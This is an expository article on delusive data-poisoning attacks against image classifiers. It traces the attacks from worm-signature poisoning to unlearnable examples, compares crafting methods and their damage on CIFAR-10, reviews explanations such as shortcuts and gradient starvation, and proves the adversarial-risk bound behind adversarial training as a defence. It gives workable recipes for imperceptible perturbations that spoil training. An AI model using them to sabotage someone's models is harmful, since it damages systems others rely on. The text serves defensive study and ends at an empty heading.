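# Delusive attacks on training data and the adversarial-risk bound that counters them

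## What is a delusive attack?

A delusive attack sabotages a machine-learning model by making small changes to its training inputs, such as faint patterns laid over photographs, while leaving every label correct. The data look normal to a person, and a picture labelled "ship" still shows a ship, but a model trained on them does badly on unaltered inputs. The attack is a form of data poisoning, which covers any tampering with training data. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) gave delusive attacks a general mathematical form and proposed defending against them with adversarial training, which researchers had developed against a different threat.

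### Risk, perturbations and features

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, say an image, and returns a label y, say "cat". A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) scores each prediction. The simplest gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; neural networks usually train on a smoother loss, cross-entropy, which also penalises low confidence in the right label. The inputs and labels that the model will meet in use follow some distribution D, and the clean risk of f is its expected loss there:

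R(f, D) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Under the 0–1 loss, this is the error rate, and clean accuracy is one minus the error rate. (Tao and colleagues use "natural" instead of "clean".) Standard training looks for the f with the lowest average loss on the training examples, on the assumption that they represent D.

Networks with low clean risk can still fail badly on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a trained network misclassify them. Researchers define "slightly" by allowing only changes that stay within a ball around the original input x. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change. CIFAR-10, a benchmark used throughout this literature, has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and each image consists of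 3,072 colour values. The usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets each value move by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) follow earlier work in treating changes of that size as imperceptible. Tao and colleagues also use an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with values scaled to run from 0 to 1. That radius allows a change of a little over 2 steps in every value of an image, or a change of half the range in a single value.

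Adversarial risk replaces each input by the worst point in the ball of radius ρ around it:

R_adv(f, D, ρ) = E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ within distance ρ of x ].

It can never fall below clean risk, because x itself lies in the ball. Adversarial training minimises adversarial risk on the training data instead of average loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard way of doing it. For each training image, the procedure repeats the step

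x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇ℓ(f(x′), y)) ),

where the gradient is taken with respect to the input, α is a step size and Π pulls the point back into the ball whenever it has left. The network then updates its weights on the point that the search has reached, and the next time the image comes up the search starts afresh against the changed network. Nothing guarantees that a few such steps find the true maximum. The evidence that they come close is empirical: when Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

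*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function g from inputs to numbers. With the two labels coded as −1 and +1, a feature is useful if E[y · g(x)] is positive, meaning that it agrees with the label on average. A robust feature stays useful even when an adversary picks the worst allowed change δ for each input, so E[min y · g(x + δ)] is still positive. A non-robust feature is useful on clean data, but small changes can reverse its agreement with the label. For example, the outline of a cat's ears would be robust, while a texture slightly more common in cat photographs, and fainter than the perturbation budget, would be non-robust. Standard training does not distinguish between the two kinds, since either lowers the loss. Ilyas and colleagues also showed that non-robust features are more than noise, because networks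 trained on images whose labels matched only such features did well on the unmodified test set. Adversarial training discourages the use of non-robust features, because the worst allowed change to each input turns them against the label.

### Three moves and a two-level objective

Tao and colleagues, following an earlier paper by Feng, Cai and Zhou, describe the attack as a game. The clean training set consists of n labelled examples drawn from D. The attacker moves some or all of the inputs, each by at most ε, and keeps the original labels. The defender sees only the perturbed set, trains a model on it, and is scored by the model's clean risk. This risk is measured on D, while the training data come from a perturbed distribution D̂. The attacker does not alter the test data or the training procedure. In the version that Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) study in *Adversarial Examples Make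 Strong Poisons*, the attacker also does not know the defender's architecture or initial weights.

A delusive attack is the training-time counterpart of an adversarial example. An adversarial example is worst-case test data for a model trained on clean data, while a delusive attack creates worst-case training data for a model that will be tested on clean data. Tao and colleagues call the pair "twins of evil" in their slides. Training on poisoned images differs from adversarial training, which also uses perturbed images. As Fowl and colleagues point out, adversarial training keeps recomputing the perturbations as the network changes, which pushes the network to classify the whole ball of allowed perturbations around each image correctly. A poisoned image stays fixed, so standard training only has to fit that one point.

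The attacker's aim, written out, is to

maximise R(f_D̂, D) over every D̂ within ε of D, where f_D̂ is the classifier that minimises R(f, D̂).

"Within ε" means that no input has moved further than ε and no label has changed. The ∞-Wasserstein distance between distributions makes this condition precise. The objective has two levels because the attacker's optimisation contains the defender's. The attacker chooses the training data, but the damage depends on the model the defender obtains by minimising loss on that data.

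For simple models such as support vector machines, an attacker can solve the inner problem exactly. For neural networks, Fowl and colleagues explain that a single gradient step on the data would require unrolling an entire training run and differentiating back through it, and the attack needs many such steps. Attackers therefore use approximations, but even these can be slow. Tao and colleagues timed the method of Feng, Cai and Zhou at 7,412 minutes on CIFAR-10, or about five days. Their own simpler attacks, which avoid the two-level problem, took under 40 minutes and mostly did comparable damage.

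The worst possible attack has been computed exactly only for small models and datasets. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) encodes training and testing as one optimisation problem, so that a solver can prove a solution optimal. Its models have a single linear layer and its datasets have at most 320 training examples. On one dataset of 100 points, where the attacker could flip labels, the solver proved the optimum within an hour only for five flips or fewer. Nobody knows the worst delusive attack on a realistic network. Any accuracy that a paper reports under attack shows the effect of one heuristic, and a better attack might lower it further, so it is useful to have a bound that covers every permitted perturbation.

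### Other kinds of poisoning, and why cleaning fails

Poisoning attacks differ in what the attacker alters and wants to achieve. The taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates availability attacks, which degrade a model's overall performance, from targeted and backdoor attacks, which aim at a small set of inputs. A targeted attack might make a face recogniser misidentify one particular person without affecting the results for anyone else. A backdoor attack plants a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, so that the model errs when the patch appears and behaves normally otherwise. A delusive attack is an availability attack. It needs no trigger and causes errors on ordinary inputs.

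Label flipping, a cruder method, can also ruin a model's overall accuracy, for example by marking cats as dogs. This may take a large share of false labels, according to NIST, and anyone who looks at the examples can see that they are wrong. Attacks that keep the labels correct are called "clean-label" attacks. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, describes them as stealthier because they survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. They are also suitable when the attacker doesn't control the labels, as in NIST's example of malware detection, where anyone can submit files to a shared platform and antivirus tools supply the labels.

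The usual remedies for bad data work poorly against this attack. Correcting labels does not help because every label is already right, and Tao and colleagues note that an example stays harmful even after an expert has confirmed its label. Filters that discard suspicious examples rely, as NIST describes them, on poisoned examples looking different from regular ones. One well-known method drops an example if adding it to the training set lowers the model's accuracy. When the attacker has perturbed every example, there are no regular ones to compare against, and a filter that did recognise the perturbation would discard the entire training set. Monitoring helps somewhat because a collapse in accuracy usually shows up in routine metrics, but the defender needs clean test data to see it. A validation set split off from the same poisoned collection carries the same perturbations, so accuracy on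 it may look normal.

Most of the damage from a delusive attack disappears if a good part of the training data stays clean. Fowl and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned images did about as well as models trained on the clean images alone, and *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports much the same for several later methods. The standard experiment therefore perturbs the whole training set. The need for such wide coverage also limits who could plausibly mount the attack. *SAGE* cites an estimate that an outsider could have taken control of 0.01% of a web-scale image collection by buying expired domains, which may be enough for a backdoor but is far from every image.

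### From worm signatures to unlearnable photographs

The term comes from computer security. In 2006 Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph*, attacked Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise computer worms from samples of their network traffic. One of its learners collected the byte strings that appeared in every worm sample and then flagged new traffic only if it contained all of them. The authors imagined a worm that carries meaningless extra strings, α of them, each present in any given copy with probability p. After s samples, about αp^s of these strings will have appeared every time by chance, so the learner takes them for part of the worm. A new copy that lacks any one of them slips through, which happens at an expected rate of

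1 − p^(αp^s).

With 400 extra strings and p = 0.995, the formula gives a miss rate of about 70% after 100 samples. In one scenario, a worm infected 33% of vulnerable hosts, when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5%.

Every sample in that attack really was a worm. Newsome and colleagues chose the word "delusive", which their dictionary defines as "tending to delude, deceptive", for an adversary who supplies correctly labelled data and misleads the learner through the features alone. They contrasted this with an earlier attack on the same system, which had put harmless traffic into the worm pool and which more reliable labelling could prevent. Better labelling gives no protection against a delusive adversary. The worm setting had no equivalent of the budget ε, because the worm's author wrote the samples and could add as many spurious bytes as seemed practical.

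The idea reached deep networks in 2019, when Feng, Cai and Zhou, in *Learning to Confuse*, trained a second network to generate a bounded perturbation for every training image. Test accuracy on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST fell from 99.3% to 0.25%, though with a generous ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.032 (almost exactly 8/255), it fell from 77% to 29%. On a two-class subset of the photograph collection ImageNet, it fell from 88.5% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Tao and colleagues credit this paper with the first demonstration that such attacks work on deep networks, and identify its threat as the delusive adversary of 2006. TensorClog, another 2019 method, was much weaker. In a later comparison on CIFAR-10 by Fowl and colleagues, it left a standard network at 84% accuracy, compared with 31% for the method of Feng and colleagues.

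The attacker in Feng and colleagues' example is an organisation that agrees to release internal data for research or peer assessment but does not want the recipients to build a working model from it. Huang and colleagues took up this motive in 2021 under the name "unlearnable examples". Their typical user posts a selfie that should still look good as a profile picture but be useless for training a face recogniser. Perturbing the whole CIFAR-10 training set in this way reduced one network's accuracy from 95% to 20%. Huang and colleagues observe that a backdoor would not serve this purpose because it leaves accuracy on clean data intact.

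The idea has since spread well beyond photographs; *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) cites versions for medical images, music, graphs and text. The names for the two parties have also changed. *SoK*, a review of the field by Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), reverses them, calling the person who perturbs the data the "defender" and whoever trains on them without permission the "adversary". *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, by Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), calls them a data owner and an unauthorised user, and uses the same two-level objective. The mathematics stays the same. In the terms of the original game, the party that perturbs the data is the attacker and the party that trains on them is the defender, regardless of who is in the right.

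As a motive, data protection fits the threat model better than sabotage does. To support the sabotage motive, Tao and colleagues cite companies that scrape training data from unknown users, a survey of 28 organisations that feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning, and an accusation against an antivirus company, which denied it. None of these is a documented delusive attack. A data owner can easily perturb everything in a release, and sometimes perturbing part of it is enough. In face recognition, each person is a separate class, so perturbing one person's photographs perturbs the whole class. Fowl and colleagues perturbed only the faces of the users they wanted to protect, and recognition of those users fell from 86% to 8%.

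The owner's task is harder in another respect. A saboteur has to fool one victim, whereas the owner has to protect a published photograph against everyone who might download it, whatever training method they use, and Huang and colleagues assume that the owner cannot revise it after upload. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) therefore requires a protective perturbation to remain effective under several kinds of training, including adversarial training. A defence that protects a company from sabotage would also remove the protection from someone's photographs if an unauthorised trainer used it.

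## How do small changes to correctly labelled data spoil training?

Feng, Cai and Zhou tackled the two-level objective directly, with a method that later papers call L2C or DeepConfuse. Most later attacks replace that objective with a much easier problem and do about as much damage, which suggests that the damage has a simpler cause than clever optimisation.

### From a learned noise generator to a random pattern

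L2C's perturbations come from a generator network g_ξ, whose last layer multiplies a tanh function by ε so that no colour value can move further than the budget allows. The generator's weights ξ should

maximise Σ ℓ(f_θ*(x), y), where θ* minimises Σ ℓ(f_θ(x + g_ξ(x)), y).

Both sums run over the clean training set, which stands in for test data the attacker does not have. Feng and colleagues found that updating the two networks in simple alternation did not converge. They therefore train a classifier on perturbed images and record its weights at every step. For each recorded set of weights, they compute how one more training step on perturbed images would change the classifier, and adjust the generator so that this step raises the loss on clean images. The generator is thus trained on the effects of single steps rather than of a complete run. They repeat this cycle 500 times, each time with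 a new classifier. A small change to the objective lets the attacker choose the errors. On MNIST, an attack meant to make the classifier label each digit as the next one succeeded for about 80% of test images.

Tao and colleagues proposed five cheaper attacks, P1 to P5. The first four use a single classifier f_D, which the attacker trains on clean data and then freezes. P1, the adversarial perturbation, solves

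minimise ℓ(f_D(x′), t) over all x′ within ε of x,

where t is a wrong class that depends only on the true one, so that every ship might move towards "truck". This is the standard recipe for a targeted adversarial example, except that the result goes into the training set with its correct label, "ship". The picture still has the outline of a ship, but it also has faint features that f_D associates with trucks. A new network trained on such pictures learns to count those features as evidence for "ship", and it later meets them in clean photographs of trucks.

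P2, the hypocritical perturbation, uses the true label y instead of t. Each ship image then has more of the faint ship features than real ships have, and clean images have too few of them for a network that has come to depend on them. P1 and P2 each have a Gaussian counterpart with exact error rates. P3 and P4 are class-wide versions of P1 and P2. The attacker looks for one perturbation that works on average over the data and adds it to every image of a class, expecting a network to easily learn anything that recurs throughout a class. P5 uses no classifier. The attacker draws one random pattern per class, within the budget, and adds it to every image of that class.

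Error-minimising noise, the method of Huang and colleagues, also lowers the loss on the true label, but it trains the network and the noise together:

minimise over θ the average of [ min ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ within the budget ].

Huang and colleagues train a source network for a few steps, then adjust the noise by projected gradient descent (PGD) to lower the network's loss. They alternate between the two until the training error falls below a threshold. They deliberately limit how much the network is trained, so that changes to the noise account for much of the drop in loss. They make the noise either separately for each image or once per class.

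Tao and colleagues note that P2 is a special case of this method that uses a ready-trained classifier instead of alternating. It is much weaker than error-minimising noise. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, reaches 61% clean accuracy under P2, compared with 20% under per-image error-minimising noise and 16% under the class-wide form. A likely reason is that f_D already classifies most of its training images correctly, so P2 has little to add. A half-trained network classifies few of them correctly, so the noise itself has to supply the information about the label.

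### Damage, cost and transfer

Tao and colleagues applied each attack to the whole CIFAR-10 training set, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and then used standard training to fit a ResNet-18 to the altered data. The crafting times come from a companion comparison on the same dataset.

| Training data | Perturbation | Clean accuracy (%) | Crafting time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | none | 94.62 | – |
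| L2C | output of a trained generator | 15.76 | 7,411.9 |
| P1 | per image, towards a wrong class | 15.70 | 38.5 |
| P2 | per image, towards its own class | 61.35 | 38.5 |
| P3 | per class, towards a wrong class | 9.40 | 30.5 |
| P4 | per class, towards its own class | 13.58 | 30.5 |
| P5 | per class, random | 10.12 | 0.1 |

Guessing would score 10%, so models trained on P3 or P5 data learn nothing useful. Adversarial training on the same data brings every figure back above 80%. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points between attacks mean little. P5 does at least as much harm as L2C, although it takes six seconds and uses neither the images nor any model, whereas L2C takes five days and uses an approximation of the attacker's true objective.

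The per-image attacks depend more on how the attacker crafts the perturbations. P1 takes 100 steps of PGD towards a fixed wrong class and works, and Fowl and colleagues took 250 steps and got one of the strongest attacks known. Huang and colleagues took only 20 steps to make an adversarial perturbation for each image, and networks learned almost normally. Huang and colleagues concluded that such noise cannot stop training, but their attack failed because the perturbations were weakly crafted.

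An attacker seldom knows which architecture the defender will use, so Tao and colleagues tested whether the attacks work across architectures. They crafted P1 to P4 on VGG-16 and trained four other networks on the results, this time with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. P3 reduced accuracy to between 14% and 22% on all four. P1 was weaker under this budget, at 38% to 55%, and P2 was weaker still, at 74% to 80%. P5 reduced VGG-19 to 24%, ResNet-18 to 11% and ResNet-50 to 9%. However, DenseNet-121, a network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers, still reached 93.4%, compared with 93.5% when trained on clean data. Tao and colleagues suggest, without investigating further, that DenseNet-121 is less prone to rely on random patterns.

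Noise crafted against one network can also work against very different kinds of models. On MNIST, the noise that Feng and colleagues crafted against a small convolutional network also spoiled the training of random forests and support vector machines.

### Why the network neglects the picture

A faint pattern added to pictures of ships leaves the ships easy to recognise, but it can stop a network from learning what they look like, partly because of the loss function. With cross-entropy, the training signal on the score of the correct class is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to that class. If the pattern lets the network reach p = 0.999, the signal falls to a thousandth of its maximum, and features that take longer to learn, such as shape, get almost no further training. Researchers call this gradient starvation. Tao and colleagues cite it together with simplicity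 bias, the tendency of networks to settle on the simplest predictive feature even when others are available.

A dataset with a visible shortcut shows how strong this tendency can be. Each image stacks a handwritten zero on top of a car, or a one on top of a truck, so either half is enough to tell the two classes apart. Tao and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on these images, and it scored 99.9% on new images of the same kind. When they shuffled the digits, it scored 49%, no better than chance, although the cars and trucks were still there. In a delusive attack, the pattern plays the same role as the digit but is too faint for people to see.

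Two experiments check more directly whether the poisoned network is classifying the noise. Feng and colleagues fed their CIFAR-10 network only the generator's perturbations for test images, and it recovered the true label 73% of the time. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, moved perturbations between images at random and counted how often the prediction followed the perturbation. For several attacks it nearly always did, including 99.5% of the time for one. The rate was only 18% for a variant of error-minimising noise designed to withstand adversarial training. That variant also ruins accuracy, so its effect does not come simply from giving each class a pattern that works on any image.

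Starvation also helps to explain why the damage mostly disappears once part of the data is clean. Clean images lack the pattern, so their loss stays high and they go on training the network. Liu and colleagues add that the average gradients from clean and perturbed examples are close to perpendicular throughout training. If a fraction α of the data carries perturbations, one small step with learning rate η then changes the loss L on the clean examples by

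−η(1 − α)‖∇L‖².

Perturbed examples slow this progress because they take up part of each training step, but they do not counteract it. In effect, the network trains only on the clean examples.

### Shortcuts that a linear classifier can find

The gradient argument depends on a pattern that the network learns sooner than the picture. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, tested for such patterns by fitting a linear classifier to the perturbations from several attacks, without the images, giving each perturbation the label of its image. The classifier reached 100% training accuracy on L2C, on error-minimising noise and on targeted adversarial perturbations, and 91.5% on untargeted ones. The same kind of classifier reached only 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations were all linearly separable or nearly so, although none of the attacks was designed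 to make them separable.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether separable noise made from scratch would do the same damage. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, scattered random points around the corners, enlarged every coordinate into an 8 × 8 patch of pixels, and scaled the result down until it was invisible. This takes less than three seconds and uses no images. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached only 13.5% accuracy. When they perturbed only one class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.7% while accuracy on the others stayed at 94.7%, which would be expected if the network had learned to recognise the class by a pattern that clean test images lack. The noise also reduced DenseNet-121's accuracy to 10.6%, so that network's immunity to P5 does not extend to simple patterns in general, though the ℓ2 budget here was about 1.3, well above the 0.5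 used in the P5 test.

These experiments are the best evidence for the shortcut account, which explains why P5 works, why attacks with opposite objectives do similar damage, and why perturbations transfer between architectures. Yu and colleagues also call linear separability a sufficient condition, but their own results qualify this. The noise was just as separable without the enlargement into patches, yet networks trained on it with the usual random crops and mirror images kept high accuracy. A pattern therefore also has to survive whatever the defender does to the images during training.

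The noise doesn't have to be linearly separable to spoil training. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) examined autoregressive noise, which computes each pixel from its neighbours by a rule specific to the class. A linear classifier fits this noise with only 40% accuracy, compared with 54% on clean images, but a ResNet-18 trained on data with the noise scored 14%. A two-layer convolutional network can separate the noise easily. The shortcut account still holds if "simple" means simple for the kind of network being trained, but linear separability is then no longer a convenient test of simplicity.

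Perturbations that are separable on their own may no longer be separable once added to real images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that this happens for adversarial perturbations, among others. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) contains theorems implying that a linear network can fit a poisoned dataset, images included. The paper proposes to detect poisoning by testing for such a fit, since a linear network trained on clean CIFAR-10 in its experiments fitted only about 47% of the images. This test should miss attacks whose noise is no longer separable once added to the images.

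Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested whether poisoned networks learn nothing from the pictures. They froze all the layers except the last and refitted that one on 5,000 clean images. A network with random, untrained weights then reached 36%, while one trained on adversarial perturbations rose from 8% to 70%. This makes sense, because those perturbations consist of real features from other classes, which the network had learned with the wrong labels. With one random pattern per class the figure was 67%, but only for weights saved early in training. Huang and colleagues had likewise found that class-wide random noise took effect only after about 15 passes through the data, so a defender who stopped earlier could avoid most of the harm. If networks strictly preferred the simplest feature, they would learn the noise first. Class-wide error-minimising noise left features slightly worse than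 random ones at every stage of training, so it is roughly right to say that the network ignores the picture under that attack, but an exaggeration for others.

### Depth and mutual information

The separability explanation fits results from small networks especially poorly. A pattern that a linear classifier can use should mislead shallow networks at least as badly as deep ones. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, found that the perturbations misled shallow networks less. Training on adversarial perturbations cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94% to 11%, but a plain two-layer network scored 55.8% after training on them and 56.2% after training on clean data. Linear classifiers trained on poisoned images still classified more than 30% of clean test images correctly.

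Zhu and colleagues propose to look at mutual information instead. The mutual information of two random quantities A and B,

I(A, B) = E[ log( p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ) ],

is zero when they are independent and grows with how much one reveals about the other. Here A is the trained network's internal representation of a clean image, and B is its representation of the poisoned version of the same image. If the network relies on the perturbation, the two should have little in common. For a linear classifier the representation is the image itself, and a small perturbation can barely change it. A deep network can amplify the same perturbation layer by layer, which would explain why depth makes the damage worse. Autoregressive noise causes no difficulty either, since the measure does not require linear separability.

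The measured values fit the idea fairly well. On CIFAR-10, mutual information was 0.71 for clean training, 0.67 with harmless random noise, 0.64 with error-minimising noise and 0.59 with adversarial perturbations. Across ten kinds of noise, the rank correlation between the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy was 0.78. Without the harmless noise and a new attack that Zhu and colleagues designed to lower mutual information, their figures give a correlation of only 0.57 for the remaining eight. Autoregressive noise, for example, lowered mutual information more than adversarial perturbations did but reduced accuracy less. Experiments that deliberately lower mutual information give better evidence. When Zhu and colleagues added a penalty on mutual information to error-minimising noise, accuracy fell from 24% to 16%. Their new attack, which pulls the representations of same-class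 images together, reduced it to 10%.

Mutual information describes the trained network but does not explain why gradient descent produces such a network when learning from the pictures themselves would have worked as well. Explaining that still requires something like simplicity bias or gradient starvation.

Liu and colleagues propose instead that poisoning makes a deep network behave like a linear one. They crafted perturbations in about 40 seconds using only a linear classifier, and these reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 13%. They treated vulnerability to a one-step adversarial attack at test time as a sign of linearity, and all eight poisoning methods they tried increased that vulnerability. This evidence is indirect, because a network that relies on faint features would also be easy to fool in one step, whether or not it was close to linear. The explanation is also hard to reconcile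 with the results for shallow models. If a poisoned ResNet merely acted like a linear classifier, it should keep the 30% accuracy that real linear classifiers have on poisoned data, but its accuracy often drops to 10%.

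## Why does adversarial risk on poisoned data bound clean risk?

The explanations of why networks fail on poisoned data are still incomplete, but a defender can have a guarantee without settling them. Tao and colleagues proved an upper limit on clean risk that depends only on the classifier, the poisoned data and the attack budget. For any classifier f, any clean distribution D and any poisoned distribution D̂ within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of D,

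R(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂, ε).

The defender wants to keep clean risk low but cannot measure it from poisoned data. Adversarial training minimises the other side of the inequality, the adversarial risk on the poisoned data. The inequality holds for every f and every permitted perturbation, regardless of how the defender and attacker found them. It therefore covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and attackers who know that the defender will use adversarial training.

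Ordinary risk on the poisoned data gives no such limit, as the successful attacks on standard training show.

### The proof for a finite dataset

Suppose the clean training set consists of n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the attacker has replaced each xᵢ by some x̂ᵢ at most ε away, keeping the label. Then xᵢ lies in the ball of radius ε around x̂ᵢ, so it is one of the points over which adversarial risk takes its maximum:

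ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≤ max ℓ(f(x′), yᵢ) over all x′ within ε of x̂ᵢ.

Averaging both sides over the n examples gives the bound.

Suppose a defender has a poisoned picture of a ship and knows only that no colour value differs from the original by more than 8/255. A classifier that labels every picture within that range "ship" must also label the original "ship", so the defender does not have to reconstruct it. The defender also does not have to work out which pictures the attacker changed, because an unchanged picture falls within its own range.

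The argument works for any loss and any kind of classifier. It also works for any radius larger than ε, since a larger ball still contains xᵢ, but a smaller one may not. The defender can leave out points that are not valid images, such as those with negative colour values, because the original image was valid.

This version limits the average loss on the clean originals of the training examples. The defender cares about new clean data, so the theorem compares distributions instead. The defender still has only a sample from D̂, and the theorem does not address how far the sample average may differ from the expected value.

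### From datasets to distributions

In a finite dataset, each poisoned example can be matched to its original by its position in the list. Two distributions have no such built-in pairing, but a coupling provides one. A coupling of D and D̂ is a joint distribution over pairs of examples in which the first member follows D and the second follows D̂. It describes a way to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability. There are usually many couplings, and the attacker's perturbations define one of them.

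Tao and colleagues give each move from z = (x, y) to ẑ = (x̂, ŷ) the cost

c(z, ẑ) = Δ(x, x̂) if y = ŷ, and ∞ otherwise,

where Δ is the distance between inputs, for example in the ℓ∞ norm. The p-Wasserstein distance averages the p-th power of this cost and uses the cheapest plan:

W_p(D, D̂) = ( inf E[ c(z, ẑ)^p ] )^(1/p), with the infimum over all couplings.

As p grows, the longest moves dominate the average. In the limit only the longest one counts:

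W_∞(D, D̂) = inf ess sup c(z, ẑ), again over all couplings.

The essential supremum, ess sup, is the largest cost in the plan, ignoring moves whose total probability is zero.

If D puts all its probability at the point 0, and D̂ leaves 99% there and moves 1% to the point 10, then W₁ is 0.1, W₂ is 1 and W_∞ is 10. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) contrasts the "average-budget geometry" of ordinary Wasserstein balls with the "worst-displacement geometry" of W_∞. A rule that no input may move further than ε limits the worst displacement, so W_∞ is the right distance here. An attack limited only by average displacement requires a different bound.

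The infinite cost of changing a label keeps the labels correct. If the attacker relabels some cats as dogs, the proportions of the two labels change, so every plan has to change some labels and the distance is infinite. If the attacker swaps the labels of one cat and one dog, the proportions stay the same and the distance is finite. But some picture labelled "cat" then has to move to the picture of the dog, which is much further than a small budget allows.

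When W_∞(D, D̂) is at most ε, some coupling moves nothing further than ε. This is less obvious than it looks, because W_∞ is an infimum, and the definition only supplies plans whose longest moves come as close to ε as one likes. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, take a sequence of plans whose longest moves are below ε + 1/n and show that part of the sequence converges to a plan that respects ε exactly. With such a coupling γ, the finite argument carries over:

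R(f, D) = E_γ[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] ≤ E_γ[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x̂ ] = R_adv(f, D̂, ε).

The first equality holds because the loss depends only on the clean half of each pair, which follows D. The last equality holds because the maximum depends only on the poisoned half, which follows D̂. The inequality between them comes from applying the finite argument to each pair. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proves a version for the 0–1 loss by the same short argument.

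### Adversarial risk as a worst case over distributions

Tao and colleagues prove the theorem by a slightly longer route, which connects it to an older field. They consider the ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around D̂, the set of all distributions within ε of it. The distance is symmetric, because the same plan read backwards turns D̂ into D at the same cost. The clean distribution therefore lies in the ball, and its risk cannot exceed the highest risk of any distribution there:

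R(f, D) ≤ max R(f, D′) over all D′ with W_∞(D̂, D′) ≤ ε.

The proof then needs a lemma to identify the right-hand side with adversarial risk. For any distribution P,

R_adv(f, P, ε) = max R(f, P′) over all P′ with W_∞(P, P′) ≤ ε,

and the theorem uses it with P = D̂. The appendix of the 2021 paper misprints this lemma. It has the adversarial risk on D on the left, but on the right it centres the ball on D̂ and takes the expectation over D instead of D′. Read literally, it would make the adversarial risk of every classifier equal to its clean risk.

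Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) means choosing a model to minimise the highest expected loss over a set of distributions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, say that the field is commonly traced to a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. In later versions, the decision-maker has a sample and guards against the true distribution being somewhat different. A defender facing a delusive attack is in much the same position, because they have D̂ and D is within ε of it. By the lemma, adversarial training is DRO over an ∞-Wasserstein ball.

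The choice of ball affects how cautious the defender has to be. Khim and Loh (2019) note in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* that W_p never exceeds W_∞, so a W_p ball contains every distribution in the W_∞ ball of the same radius, and usually many more. A defender who minimised the worst case over a W₁ or W₂ ball would also limit clean risk, but would guard against distributions that this attacker could not have started from.

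The equality in the lemma combines two inequalities. The first, which the coupling argument proves, is that adversarial risk is at least as high as the risk on any distribution in the ∞-Wasserstein ball. The bound needs only this one. The second follows from moving each input to the worst point within distance ε. The resulting distribution is still in the ∞-Wasserstein ball, and its ordinary risk equals the adversarial risk of the original distribution.

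This second inequality shows that nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the clean data. The clean distribution might have been the worst one in the ball around D̂, since an attacker could have turned that distribution into D̂ within the budget. In that case clean risk would equal adversarial risk, and any smaller bound based only on f, D̂ and ε would be false. Real clean data seldom lie at the worst points for a classifier, so clean risk is usually well below the bound.

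### When the equality holds

Constructing the worst distribution requires that each ball contain a worst point and that these points can be chosen regularly enough for the result to have well-defined probabilities. Khim and Loh prove the equality for losses that are continuous in the input or take only finitely many values, such as the 0–1 loss. Kuhn and colleagues show that moving every input to a worst neighbour attains the maximum if the inputs come from a closed and bounded set and the loss is upper semicontinuous, meaning that it takes the higher value wherever it jumps. Both results apply to the usual image networks with cross-entropy loss, because colour values lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is continuous in the input.

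For arbitrary classifiers, adversarial risk may not be well defined. Computing it for a two-class classifier requires the probability of the set of points within ε of A, the region where the classifier outputs "+1". Probability theory normally assigns probabilities to Borel sets, a very large family built from open sets by countable operations. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows that the set of points within ε of A need not be Borel even when A is, so its probability may be undefined.

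Pydi and Jog offer two solutions. One is to enlarge the family of sets that have probabilities, after which the equality holds for every Borel-measurable loss and some others. The other, in ordinary Euclidean space, is to use Lebesgue-measurable sets and losses throughout. The problem doesn't arise for a network built from continuous layers, but a theorem stated for "any classifier" strictly needs one of these conditions. They add that neglecting measurability has led to incorrect proofs elsewhere in the theory of adversarial risk.

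### A four-point example

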